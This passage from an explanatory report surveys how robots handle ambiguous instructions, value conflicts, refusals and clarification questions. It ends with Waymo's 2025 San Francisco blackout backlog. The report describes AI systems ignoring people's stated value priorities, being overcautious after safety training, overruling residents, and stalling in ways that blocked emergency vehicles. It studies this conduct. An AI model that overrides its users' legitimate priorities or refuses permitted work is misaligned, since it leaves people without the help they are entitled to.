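3. If several actions remain, ask about those only. If one remains, announce that assumption and start. If none remains, explain why.

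For example, suppose someone says "Get the vase" when there is a plastic vase and a fragile one that the robot must not handle. The robot says it assumes they want the plastic vase, and fetches it. If a rule banned metal from the microwave, the robot could use the same method to resolve the request about the two bowls without asking.

Assuming that the speaker meant a permissible interpretation saves time when people mean well, but it is riskier when the robot has ruled out dozens of interpretations and only one is left. The speaker may have wanted something forbidden, or something the robot hasn't seen. Jackson and Williams suggest asking for confirmation when a wrong assumption could have serious consequences.

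In a test of the method, 80 people each watched one of two videos in which a person alone in an office asks Pepper to steal "the cash box". There are two boxes. In one video, Pepper asks whether the person means the green or the red one. In the other, it says that it can't steal either because stealing is forbidden.

| What viewers rated | Effect of the new reply | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| How intelligent the robot seemed | Higher | 798 |
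| How appropriate its reply was | Higher | 7,691 |
| Whether it would be permissible for the robot to steal the box | Lower | 19 |
| Whether the robot would consider that permissible | Lower | 12,924 |

A Bayes factor of 19 means the results were 19 times as likely if the new reply lowered the rating as they were if it made no difference. The factor measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect.

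The person gives the same order in both videos, so the order can't explain the difference, as it might have in 2019. The experiment had no third group that heard no reply, so it can't show whether the question weakened the norm against stealing or the refusal strengthened it. The first video also stops before Pepper would have refused. The viewers only gave ratings, so it isn't known whether such questions change how people behave.

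A robot controlled by a vision-language-action (VLA) model needs a planner or a separate safety component that can refuse dangerous instructions. Chang and colleagues tested eight VLA models and found that they almost never refused such instructions. The models did little harm only because they could rarely carry out the tasks, and training them to do the tasks increased the harm.

In the cash-box video, Pepper was unsure what "the cash box" referred to but had a fixed rule against stealing, so its uncertainty was semantic, not moral. Such rules are less useful when every available action is allowed and each serves a different value.

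### Defaults in RobotValues

Suppose water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. A robot could mop up the water before someone slips, or it could try to comfort her. *ROBOT VALUES* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 8,707 household scenes of this kind, with 59,612 candidate actions, or about seven per scene.

Language models wrote the scenarios around World Values Survey profiles of people from 64 countries, and proposed actions that served different values. They then wrote imagined reactions from the people affected, which they used to label the value behind each action. An image generator produced a picture of each scene from the robot's viewpoint. Automatic filters and a manual check of the images removed nearly half of the original 16,000 scenarios.

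Han and colleagues tested ten vision-language models used in robotics. They first asked each model five times per scene to choose the most appropriate action, changing the order of the options each time. The models tended to choose actions that put safety and accommodation (fitting in with people's routines) ahead of privacy and protecting sensitive information.

The researchers then told the models which value to put first. The averages below follow from their results for the ten models.

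| | Requested value matches the default | Requested value conflicts with the default |
|---|---|---|
| Ten models, average | 74% | 19% |
| Choosing at random | About 35% | About 20% |
| Always repeating the default | 100% | 0% |
| Always following the instruction | 100% | 100% |

When the requested value conflicted with the default, the models chose wrongly about 80% of the time, no better than chance. Some of these errors came from matching actions to the wrong values. But even when a model could correctly identify the value an action served, it followed the conflicting instruction in only 16–29% of cases.

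Fine-tuning one of the models, Qwen3-VL-2B, raised its accuracy in conflicting cases from 18% to 78%, so the failure isn't inevitable. But the test scenes came from the same process as the training scenes, and on a separate set of questions about values, without robots, accuracy rose only from 48% to 54%.

The ten models were also small, so the result may not apply to the strongest current ones. In *NormAct*, larger planners did much better when given a specific cue, and most of the frontier models that Kim and colleagues tested usually followed a household's stated rules. However, a house rule is easier to apply than an instruction to put privacy first, because it usually specifies the action to take.

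### Certainty or bias?

Synthetic scenes let researchers compare models on thousands of conflicts without putting cameras in people's homes. Researchers can see whether a model consistently favors one value and whether an instruction changes that preference. Because language models wrote both the scenes and the reactions, the results can't show what real residents would want. The benchmark also doesn't define a correct default choice, so a preference for safety over privacy isn't necessarily a mistake.

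Forced choices don't show how close a decision was. A model with only a 55 to 45 preference for safety over privacy in every scene would still produce a clear ranking over thousands of scenes. The format also leaves out plans that serve two values in turn, such as mopping up the water and then sitting with the woman.

A model that makes the same choice every time may have good reasons, or it may just have learned a habit. Changing the stakes would be one way to find out. If the spill were a few drops on a carpet and the woman were sobbing, a robot that was weighing the two values should be more willing to comfort her. If it still mopped first, its default would look more like bias.

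The effect of instructions is less informative, because some defaults should be hard to override. A robot should resist an instruction to put efficiency ahead of a child's safety, but it has little reason to resist a resident's request to put their own privacy first when nobody is in danger. The results from RobotValues suggest bias more than well-founded certainty, since the models performed at chance even though every candidate action had passed a check for major safety problems.

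### Five agents in a rescue simulation

A rebel agent may depart from a user's order when it has a reason to. In *Moral Rebel Agents* (September 2026), Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo compared five agent designs in a simulated search and rescue. The user tells the agent to save one particular person, but four others also need rescuing. Some areas are hazardous, and entering them breaks a moral rule.

Each of the 1,000 scenarios used a 20-by-20 grid. The agent could carry two people at a time, and anyone it hadn't reached within 45 time units died. In one version, each step into a hazardous square took six time units instead of one. The table gives results for the other version, in which entering a hazardous square broke the rule but didn't slow the agent down.

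| Agent | How it decides | Saved the assigned person | Entered hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | Follows the order | 100% | Yes |
| Utilitarian | Also picks up others nearby if this raises its score | 63.3% | Yes |
| Deontic | Follows the order but avoids hazards | 81.1% | Never |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Picks up others nearby and avoids hazards | 50.7% | Never |
| Dutiful | Does the same, but only if it can still save the assigned person | 81.1% | Never |

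The dutiful agent rescued an average of 1.54 people, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent, so keeping its commitment didn't mean saving fewer people. When hazards did slow the agents, the dutiful agent rescued the most people of the five. The amoral agent's success rate with the assigned person fell to 72.6%, below the deontic agent's 81.3%, because its direct routes through hazards now took too long.

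Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that keeping commitments is a separate part of moral decision-making. The dutiful agent's advantage may also come partly from looking further ahead. The utilitarian score gives 50 points for having someone on board and subtracts one for each unit of time, so picking up a person five squares away gains about 45 points if nobody dies on the way. The utilitarian agent compares its current situation with the one just after the pickup, so it ignores the assigned person's death if that comes later. A utilitarian agent that planned the whole trip would often also have reason to collect the assigned person first.

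None of the five agents represents moral uncertainty. The amoral agent ignores moral considerations, and each of the other four resolves conflicts by a fixed procedure. In the version shown in the table, hazards do no damage and take no extra time, yet the deontic and dutiful agents fail to save the assigned person in about 19% of scenarios. An agent unsure whether the rule against entering hazards was worth this loss would need a credence in the rule and a measure of what was at stake. These agents have no credences, so one whose designers were 51% confident in the rule would act the same as one whose designers were certain of it.

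With expected choiceworthiness and some forms of voting, the agent's choice would depend on both how likely it thinks each moral theory is to be right and how much is at stake under each one. Even the planner in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, which can hold several moral theories, ranks them instead of assigning them probabilities.

### Letting people contest a robot's priorities

Designers could also leave the moral question open and give the people affected a way to see and challenge the robot's priorities. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) tests robots' choices about whom to help first against the Moral Machine Experiment, which collected about 40 million decisions from people around the world on dilemmas for self-driving cars. Preferences in that experiment differed between groups of countries, so any single default will seem wrong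 to many people.

*Designing for Disagreement* (Ng, 2026) proposes a three-part procedure. The organisation running the robot first approves a short menu of priority rules, such as urgent needs first or first come, first served. Authorised staff then choose one for a particular place and time. Whenever the robot makes someone wait, it tells people which rule it is using, and they can contest the decision.

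Ng's example is a guide robot in a busy station. A tourist asks for directions just as someone else, in distress, reports a lost wallet. The robot helps the distressed person first and tells the tourist that urgent needs have priority. The tourist can ask for an explanation or for a member of staff, but can't change the rule. The robot keeps a record so that staff can review the case and perhaps revise the menu.

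This would make a robot's values much easier to see than the defaults in RobotValues, but Ng hasn't tested it with users and points out several risks. People may trust the displayed rule too readily (automation bias). Some will find it harder than others to complain, and some won't try because they expect complaining to be useless. The procedure also relies on an organisation that can choose sensible rules and review complaints.

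Contesting a decision works best when the harm is small or reversible. The tourist loses a few minutes, but a complaint on behalf of someone who has missed an important dose of medicine may come too late. Homes also usually have no independent member of staff, and the relative who sets the robot's priorities may be the person the resident wants to complain about.

### When should a robot defer to a person?

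Deferring to people on moral questions has clear advantages. A resident has authority over their own life and often knows things the robot doesn't. The robot's values may also be wrong in ways it can't detect.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) supports deference using a formal model of a robot that learns its owner's preferences from their orders. If the robot models those preferences perfectly, it can do better by deciding when to obey than by always obeying. But if its model leaves out something the owner cares about, the robot obeys less often than it should, so one that accounts for health but not privacy would overrule the resident too often. Including irrelevant considerations makes the robot more obedient, so the paper recommends the more complex model when designers want to err on the side of obedience.

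That argument concerns what is good for the owner, so it helps little when the owner is the wrongdoer. The theft isn't acceptable just because the robot has correctly learned that its owner wants the cash box. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) suggests when a user should be able to override a refusal.

| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
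|---|---|
| The robot can't do the task | No |
| Danger to the user | Yes |
| Danger to the surroundings, including other people | No |
| Damage to the robot | In an emergency |
| The task is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| The robot has something more useful to do | In an emergency |

The user would have to show that they had the authority and accept liability. To override a moral or legal objection, they would also have to go through a structured dialogue with the robot.

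Slavkovik and colleagues don't allow a user to override danger to bystanders, partly because bystanders, unlike the user, can't consent to the risk. The same reasoning seems to apply to many unethical orders. In one of their examples, a robot refuses to send phishing emails, and the recipients haven't consented either. Liability may deter a careless user, but it won't stop someone who expects never to be caught. It would be more consistent to let users override a robot's objections about their own welfare but not about serious harm to others.

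Value conflicts and doubtful orders can be hard to separate. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) describes a care-home resident who asks a robot to fetch a bag that may contain cigarettes. The paper's robot is allowed to disobey, but it should explain why and suggest an alternative if it can. If smoking endangers only the resident, disobeying looks paternalistic. If he would smoke in a shared room, the other residents' safety matters too.

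How a robot refuses also affects whether people will keep working with it. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, asked people to rate robots' responses to risky orders, such as lifting a crate that was too heavy. People trusted refusals most when the robot offered an alternative, such as fetching a trolley, and found refusals that expressed concern the most empathic. A trusted refusal can still be a mistake, and the safety-focused training methods that Kuzmenko and Shvai tested in simulation also made agents more likely to be too cautious.

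Sometimes a robot has nobody to defer to. If a resident has collapsed, the robot can't ask whether they still want privacy. It can consider their earlier wishes, but a request to be left alone probably wasn't meant to cover a medical emergency. The rescue agents face a similar problem because the user gave the order in advance and can't revise it. The dutiful agent will always protect its chance of saving the assigned person, even if the user would have preferred it to save two others.

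More often, several people are present and disagree. This was the hardest of the six settings in the benchmark by Kim and colleagues. GPT-6 Astra, the best model, passed 77% of these episodes, and the other frontier models from 2026 passed 62–71%. Negotiation was also among the models' weakest skills in ordinary household episodes. Each episode had one appropriate outcome, so the models sometimes failed even where the designers saw no real moral doubt.

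*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that negotiates internally on behalf of the people it serves. Each person ranks considerations from 1 to 5. In the paper's example, the robot is guiding Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom, when Bob, who is elderly, asks for help finding a pharmacy. Bob gives 5 points to people with small children, 3 to urgent needs and 4 to elderly people. By Bob's values, Alice's request scores 8 and his scores 4. By Alice's values, her request scores 7 and his scores 2. Her request scores higher both times, so the robot continues to help her.

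In simulation, the robot's decisions matched the expected ones in all 90 test cases. This shows that the program applies people's stated values correctly, but the researchers invented both the people and their values. If each person's values favour their own request, the negotiation ends without agreement and the robot falls back on a default such as first come, first served. Suppose the resident asks to be left alone, and the relative then tells the robot to go in and remind them about the pills. Under that default, the robot would obey the resident only because they spoke first, not because the pills and the room are theirs.

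## Choosing whether to act, look, ask or stop

Once a robot detects that it is uncertain, it can act on its best guess, look again, ask someone or stop. Each option has drawbacks. The right choice depends on how bad a mistake would be, whether the robot could undo it, and whether looking again or asking would change the decision.

### Putting costs on the two bowls

Suppose the robot is 80% sure that the relative meant the plastic bowl. The penalty is 10 points for a mistake and 1 point for a question, because a question interrupts the relative. Acting at once has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 10, or 2 points, so the robot should ask. If the penalty for a mistake is only 3 points, the expected penalty for acting is 0.6 and the robot should act.

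Looking again doesn't help in either case, because the bowls are already in plain view. If a look carries a penalty of 0.5, the robot takes the penalty and is still only 80% sure.

Asking is less attractive if people make mistakes. When 10% of answers are wrong, asking has an average penalty of 2 (1 for the interruption plus 0.1 × 10 for the errors), which is no better than acting. The table adds a more dangerous mistake and the option of leaving both bowls alone, which has a penalty of 4 because the food stays cold.

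| Response | Mistake costs 3 | Mistake costs 10 | Mistake costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the best guess | 0.6 | 2 | 10 |
| Look again, then act | 1.1 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| Ask, if answers are always right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ask, if 10% of answers are wrong | 1.3 | 2 | 6 |
| Leave both bowls alone | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the last column, leaving the bowls alone is better than asking an unreliable person and doing whatever they say. It is better still for the robot to ask, heat the plastic bowl if the answer confirms its guess, and otherwise leave both bowls alone. This plan has an expected loss of about 3.

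If *p* is the robot's confidence in its best guess, *L* the cost of a mistake, *c* the cost of a question and *e* the share of wrong answers, asking and then following the answer beats acting when

$$(1-p-e)\,L > c$$

If people always answer its questions correctly, the robot should act without asking once its confidence passes 1 − *c*/*L*, where *c* is the burden of asking and *L* is the harm from a mistake. The threshold is 67% when a mistake is 3 times as bad as asking, 90% when it is 10 times as bad and 98% when it is 50 times as bad. *When to Make a Decision* (2026) proposes that a mobile robot carry out a task once its confidence passes a set threshold. If the threshold were the same for every task, the robot would ask too often about harmless tasks or too rarely about dangerous ones.

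*Value of Information* (2026) gives the general rule for deciding whether to ask a question. The value of a question is the expected value of deciding after the answer, minus the value of deciding now. The agent subtracts a penalty for asking, then picks the question with the highest result, provided that result is positive. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses a related idea, expected regret, to model when people themselves ask for clarification.

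A question is useful only if its answer can affect what happens next. According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a question's information value can't be positive if the answer doesn't change the agent's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its actions. Even an answer that changes the robot's beliefs may be useless if it doesn't change which action is best. If the relative were wrong more than 20% of the time, for example, the robot should heat the plastic bowl whatever they said, so it would have no reason to ask.

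The numbers this rule requires are harder to obtain than the rule itself. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), which tests a text assistant on ambiguous questions, penalizes messages by length. The penalty is zero for assistant messages of up to 100 words and user messages of up to 50, then rises to 1 at twice those lengths. Under this measure, a robot would incur no penalty for asking "Which bowl?", even if it had to wake someone up to ask.

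### Mistakes the robot can undo

If the robot can undo a mistake, it loses only the time and effort of undoing it. Putting the wrong bowl in the microwave wastes a few seconds, but pressing start with that bowl inside could cause a fire. The robot can therefore pick up the plastic bowl and ask on the way whether it is the right one, as long as it gets the answer before pressing start.

A mistake can be corrected only if someone notices it. In *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) list five constraints that matter more for robots than for software, including actions that can't be undone and outcomes that the agent can't verify. These two make each other worse, because a robot won't undo a mistake it hasn't noticed. Of the 64 benchmarks that Chen and colleagues analysed, only 3 explicitly assessed whether an agent could judge the outcome of its own actions.

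### Treating the wrong kind of uncertainty

If a robot wrongly attributes its uncertainty about the bowls to its camera, it will keep taking pictures, losing 0.5 points for each, without becoming more certain. It can also make the opposite mistake and ask the relative what is behind the cereal box when it could lean over and see.

*Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* shows both problems on a real robot arm with a camera near its gripper. It compares four strategies, each tried once in each of nine tabletop scenes.

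| Strategy | Found the right object | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Choose from the first picture | 2 of 9 | 0 |
| Ask about one object at a time, without moving the camera | 7 of 9 | 9 |
| Ask the person to choose between descriptions, without moving the camera | 7 of 9 | 8 |
| Look first, and ask if that isn't enough | 9 of 9 | 3 |

The two strategies in which the robot only asked questions failed when the right box was out of view. In one of these scenes, the robot asked about the boxes it could see, and the person's reply led it to the wrong one. Asking arguably made things worse, because the reply seemed to resolve the robot's uncertainty.

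But looking first can take more effort than asking. The robot took 16 new views to find out which of two books with the same title was the first volume, while the other two strategies needed only one question. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* recommends asking when a question can resolve the ambiguity with less effort than more sensing or probing.

A robot can also mistake a lack of skill for an unclear instruction. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), the robot tries to tell the two apart by generating ten possible movement sequences and predicting the result of each. A vision-language model describes the predicted results in words, and the program adds the option "none of the above". As in KnowNo, conformal prediction decides which options to keep. The robot acts if one movement is left and asks a question if several options are left. If only "none of the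 above" is left, it asks a person to take over the controls and demonstrate the task, because no answer about the person's wishes would help.

Yuan and colleagues measured the share of each attempt in which a person had to step in. For putting a cup in a bin, the share was 6% with the new method, 10% when a person watched and intervened at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help because several copies of its model disagreed. For inserting a block, the shares were 5%, 6% and 26%. Copies can disagree even when all their movements would work, which helps explain why the last method needed the most help. The comparison counts each spoken question as a single time step, which favours the new method, but it leaves out the effort of watching every attempt, which favours the method that relies on a watcher.

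Separating sources of uncertainty can also reduce task success. In Matsnev's experiments, average success fell from 28.6% when agents reported a single confidence number to 27.0% when they also reported their doubt about the request. Matsnev found that agents sometimes devoted so much of their reasoning to whether the request was complete that they neglected the task. Success hardly changed on the simulated household tasks.

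The doubt scores were also not comparable across models. When Matsnev raised the level of doubt that triggered a question from 0.5 to 0.75, the share of incomplete household requests that led GPT-5.1 to ask a question fell from 48% to 4%. For DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, the share was above 90% at both levels.

These household tasks were text only, with no camera or gripper. Tracking doubt about the request separately should also work for robots, because it doesn't depend on how the agent senses or moves. But a robot would need to divide its confidence in an action further, since low confidence could come from a poor view or a weak grip.

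### A mixed case, step by step

Suppose the relative says "Take her the medicine", and three boxes are on the table with their labels facing away. The robot doesn't know what is in the boxes, which one the relative means, whether it can grip a flat box, or whether it should disturb the resident.

1. It looks at the labels. Suppose this costs 0.2, and there is a 50% chance that only one box turns out to be medicine, which would make a question unnecessary. Looking first then costs 0.2 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.7 on average, compared with 1 for asking straight away.
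2. If there are several medicines, it asks which one the relative means, and whether the resident keeps any of them on the table for a reason. One interruption covers both the semantic and the contextual uncertainty.
3. It lifts the box slightly above the table, where dropping it would do no harm. If the box slips, the robot tries another grip or asks the relative to carry it. Asking again which box they meant would be useless.
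4. It decides whether to go in. Nothing so far has settled that, and the relative may not be the right person to defer to. The robot can leave this until last because it can put the medicine outside the door if it decides not to knock.

Looking first also improves the question the robot asks. In one of the nine tabletop scenes, a robot that hadn't moved its camera asked about an "object on the right with a colorful pattern". The robot that looked first could name three medicines, and the person replied that they wanted one for stomach problems.

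### When an answer comes too late

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly an answer becomes less useful to software agents during a task. They removed one piece of information from each task and supplied it after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the full task usually took. The results below are for short tasks using online tools, and each figure is the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

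| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Given from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (what to produce) | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input (which data to use) | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

An answer about the goal helped almost as much 10% of the way through the task as at the start, but most of its benefit was gone by 30%. Information about inputs helped less and had stopped helping by 70%. Gulati and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the work depends on the missing information. Nearly every action depends on the goal, while only some depend on a particular input, and agents can partly work out inputs by exploring.

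The abstract makes a stronger claim, that any answer after the halfway point is worse than none, but the paper's results contradict it. In code-repair tasks with a missing constraint, success was 0.68 when the answer came 90% of the way through and 0.56 when it never came.

The researchers also let three models from 2025 decide when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but that seems harsh because all the tasks lacked some information, and its bigger problem was asking too late.

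The reason for the decline probably applies in a kitchen too, and more strongly, because a robot can't restore a broken plate the way software restores a file. The exact percentages won't carry over. A robot told to clear the table should find out at the start whether the relative wants everything removed or only the dirty plates. It can ask which cupboard the clean bowls belong in when it gets to them. Learning a rule about the medicine is useful until the robot touches the packet, so when to ask about such a rule depends more on when the next irreversible action comes than on how much of the task is done.

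### What questions cost people

All these comparisons assume the person is available. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, tested what happens when a robot has to rely on strangers. Researchers secretly controlled what looked like a delivery robot, stuck in front of a puddle with leaves in it on a university campus. A pair of lenses on the robot flipped open, and anyone who bent down to look through them saw a picture of the puddle and a request for help, which they could answer by speaking.

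Individuals or groups helped the robot 29 times in 15.5 hours, or about once every half hour, though some of that time was spent on interviews and moving the robot back. The foot traffic that Yu and colleagues report implies that about 13,000 people passed, so the robot got help about once for every 450 passers-by. A waving flag and a beep didn't significantly increase the number of people who helped.

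Yu and colleagues interviewed 21 people who noticed the robot but walked on. Nine hadn't realised it needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine knew it needed help but left it alone, mostly because it was someone else's property or they felt unqualified.

Of the people who helped, ten said they trusted the robot more afterwards, six said their trust hadn't changed, and one trusted it less. Some thought a robot that recognised its own uncertainty must be intelligent, and others believed they were helping it learn. These results are encouraging, but these people had chosen to stop, the question was easy, and the delay didn't affect them. They also met the robot only once, so the study can't show how people feel about being asked repeatedly.

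Frequent questions probably have a different effect at home. KnowNo's kitchen robot asked about most requests, and someone asked that often may start answering without listening. Both *c* and *e* in the formula would then rise. In the bowl example, asking had no benefit once 10% of the answers were wrong. A robot that asks about trivial things may therefore get worse answers when it asks about medicine. Some people may also conclude that it is incompetent, whatever they thought of its first question.

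Yu and colleagues point out that bystanders who help a robot are doing unpaid work for its owner, and that strangers may give unreliable answers. A company can avoid both problems by paying trained staff to answer remotely, but the staff must then keep up with the robots' questions.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and delayed answers added to the congestion.

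Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator a more detailed account. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours, but at about 5 pm requests for assistance rose far above the usual level, replies slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions until someone answered. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. It recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car couldn't proceed without outside assistance, though not all involved dark signals. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it.

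After a public hearing in March 2026, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported that Waymo cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo acknowledged a "small number of instances" of cars obstructing emergency vehicles. The authority's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis is almost certainly a count of stops rather than individual cars, since Waymo had only 829 cars there.

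Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He seems right about the individual car, since pausing for a few seconds to check an unusual junction is reasonable when the answer comes promptly. The plan failed because hundreds of cars needed to check at the same time.

To see why, suppose 800 cars are on the road and each has a 1% chance of needing help in any minute. If their needs are independent, about 8 requests arrive per minute and hardly ever more than 20, so a team that can answer 20 a minute seems more than large enough. If a power cut then raises every car's chance to 5%, 40 requests arrive in the first minute and a queue starts to grow. Waiting cars don't send new requests, so the queue levels off, but only when half the fleet is waiting. By then each car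 waits about 20 minutes.

Waymo's team of remote workers was probably small compared with its fleet. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide in February for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

The model leaves out the fact that waiting cars block other traffic, which makes the problem worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free certain cars first. Smith suggests this is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

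Asking therefore did more harm just when the cars were asking most. Suppose a car is 99% sure that it can cross safely, and a mistake counts as a loss of 1,000. Crossing has an expected loss of 10. Asking has a loss of perhaps 1 if the answer takes ten seconds, but the loss could easily be 50 if the car blocks a junction for 20 minutes. A car that assumes every answer will be quick will ask in both cases. To choose better, it would need to know how long the queue for answers is and include the delay to everyone behind it.

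Hiring more staff would help, but the cars were all uncertain for the same reason, so one piece of information could have answered many of their questions. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a whole area as having a blackout, which should greatly reduce the number of questions. But a shared answer can be wrong for many cars at once. During the outage, police directed traffic at some junctions, where treating the signal as a four-way stop would be a mistake. In November 2026, Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo had issued a recall over how its cars handled manually controlled intersections and closed freeway lanes.

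Regulators could test for such failures before they happen. A paper co-written by the law professor Matthew Wansley, quoted in Smart Cities Dive, proposes requiring robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the engineer Missy Cummings called for regulation of remote assistance. Senator Markey's office (2026) found a "patchwork of safety practices" across the industry.

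### When stopping is dangerous

Methods that have a robot ask whenever it is unsure usually assume that waiting does no harm. This is true of a robot arm at a laboratory table but not of a car in a junction.

When an automated car can't continue its trip, it should reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Smith has argued for years that the industry standard should set a minimum for what counts as one. A level 4 car has to reach a safe state without a person's help, so Smith thinks that if a car just pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, it arguably belongs in level 3, a lower category of automation.

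A stop that is safe at first can also become unsafe over time. Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymo cars idling in holiday traffic in July ran out of power and blocked the road for hours. Without power, they could not move even if someone told them where to go.

A home robot also needs a plan for how to stop, because stopping immediately can be dangerous. If it becomes unsure while carrying a pan of hot oil, it should put the pan down out of a child's reach and then ask. If a failure alarm goes off while it is lifting the resident out of a chair, freezing may be worse than lowering them slowly. If it stops in a doorway during a fire, it blocks the way out.

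The robot also has to decide how long to wait. Suppose it loses 0.5 points for each minute it waits and 2 points if it acts on its best guess. It should wait for a reliable answer only if it expects one within four minutes. If the relative usually replies within seconds and has said nothing for a minute, they have probably left the room, so the robot should expect a much longer wait than it did when it asked. With the two bowls, it could then heat the plastic one. If a mistake could start a fire, it should leave both on the counter, even though the food will go cold.
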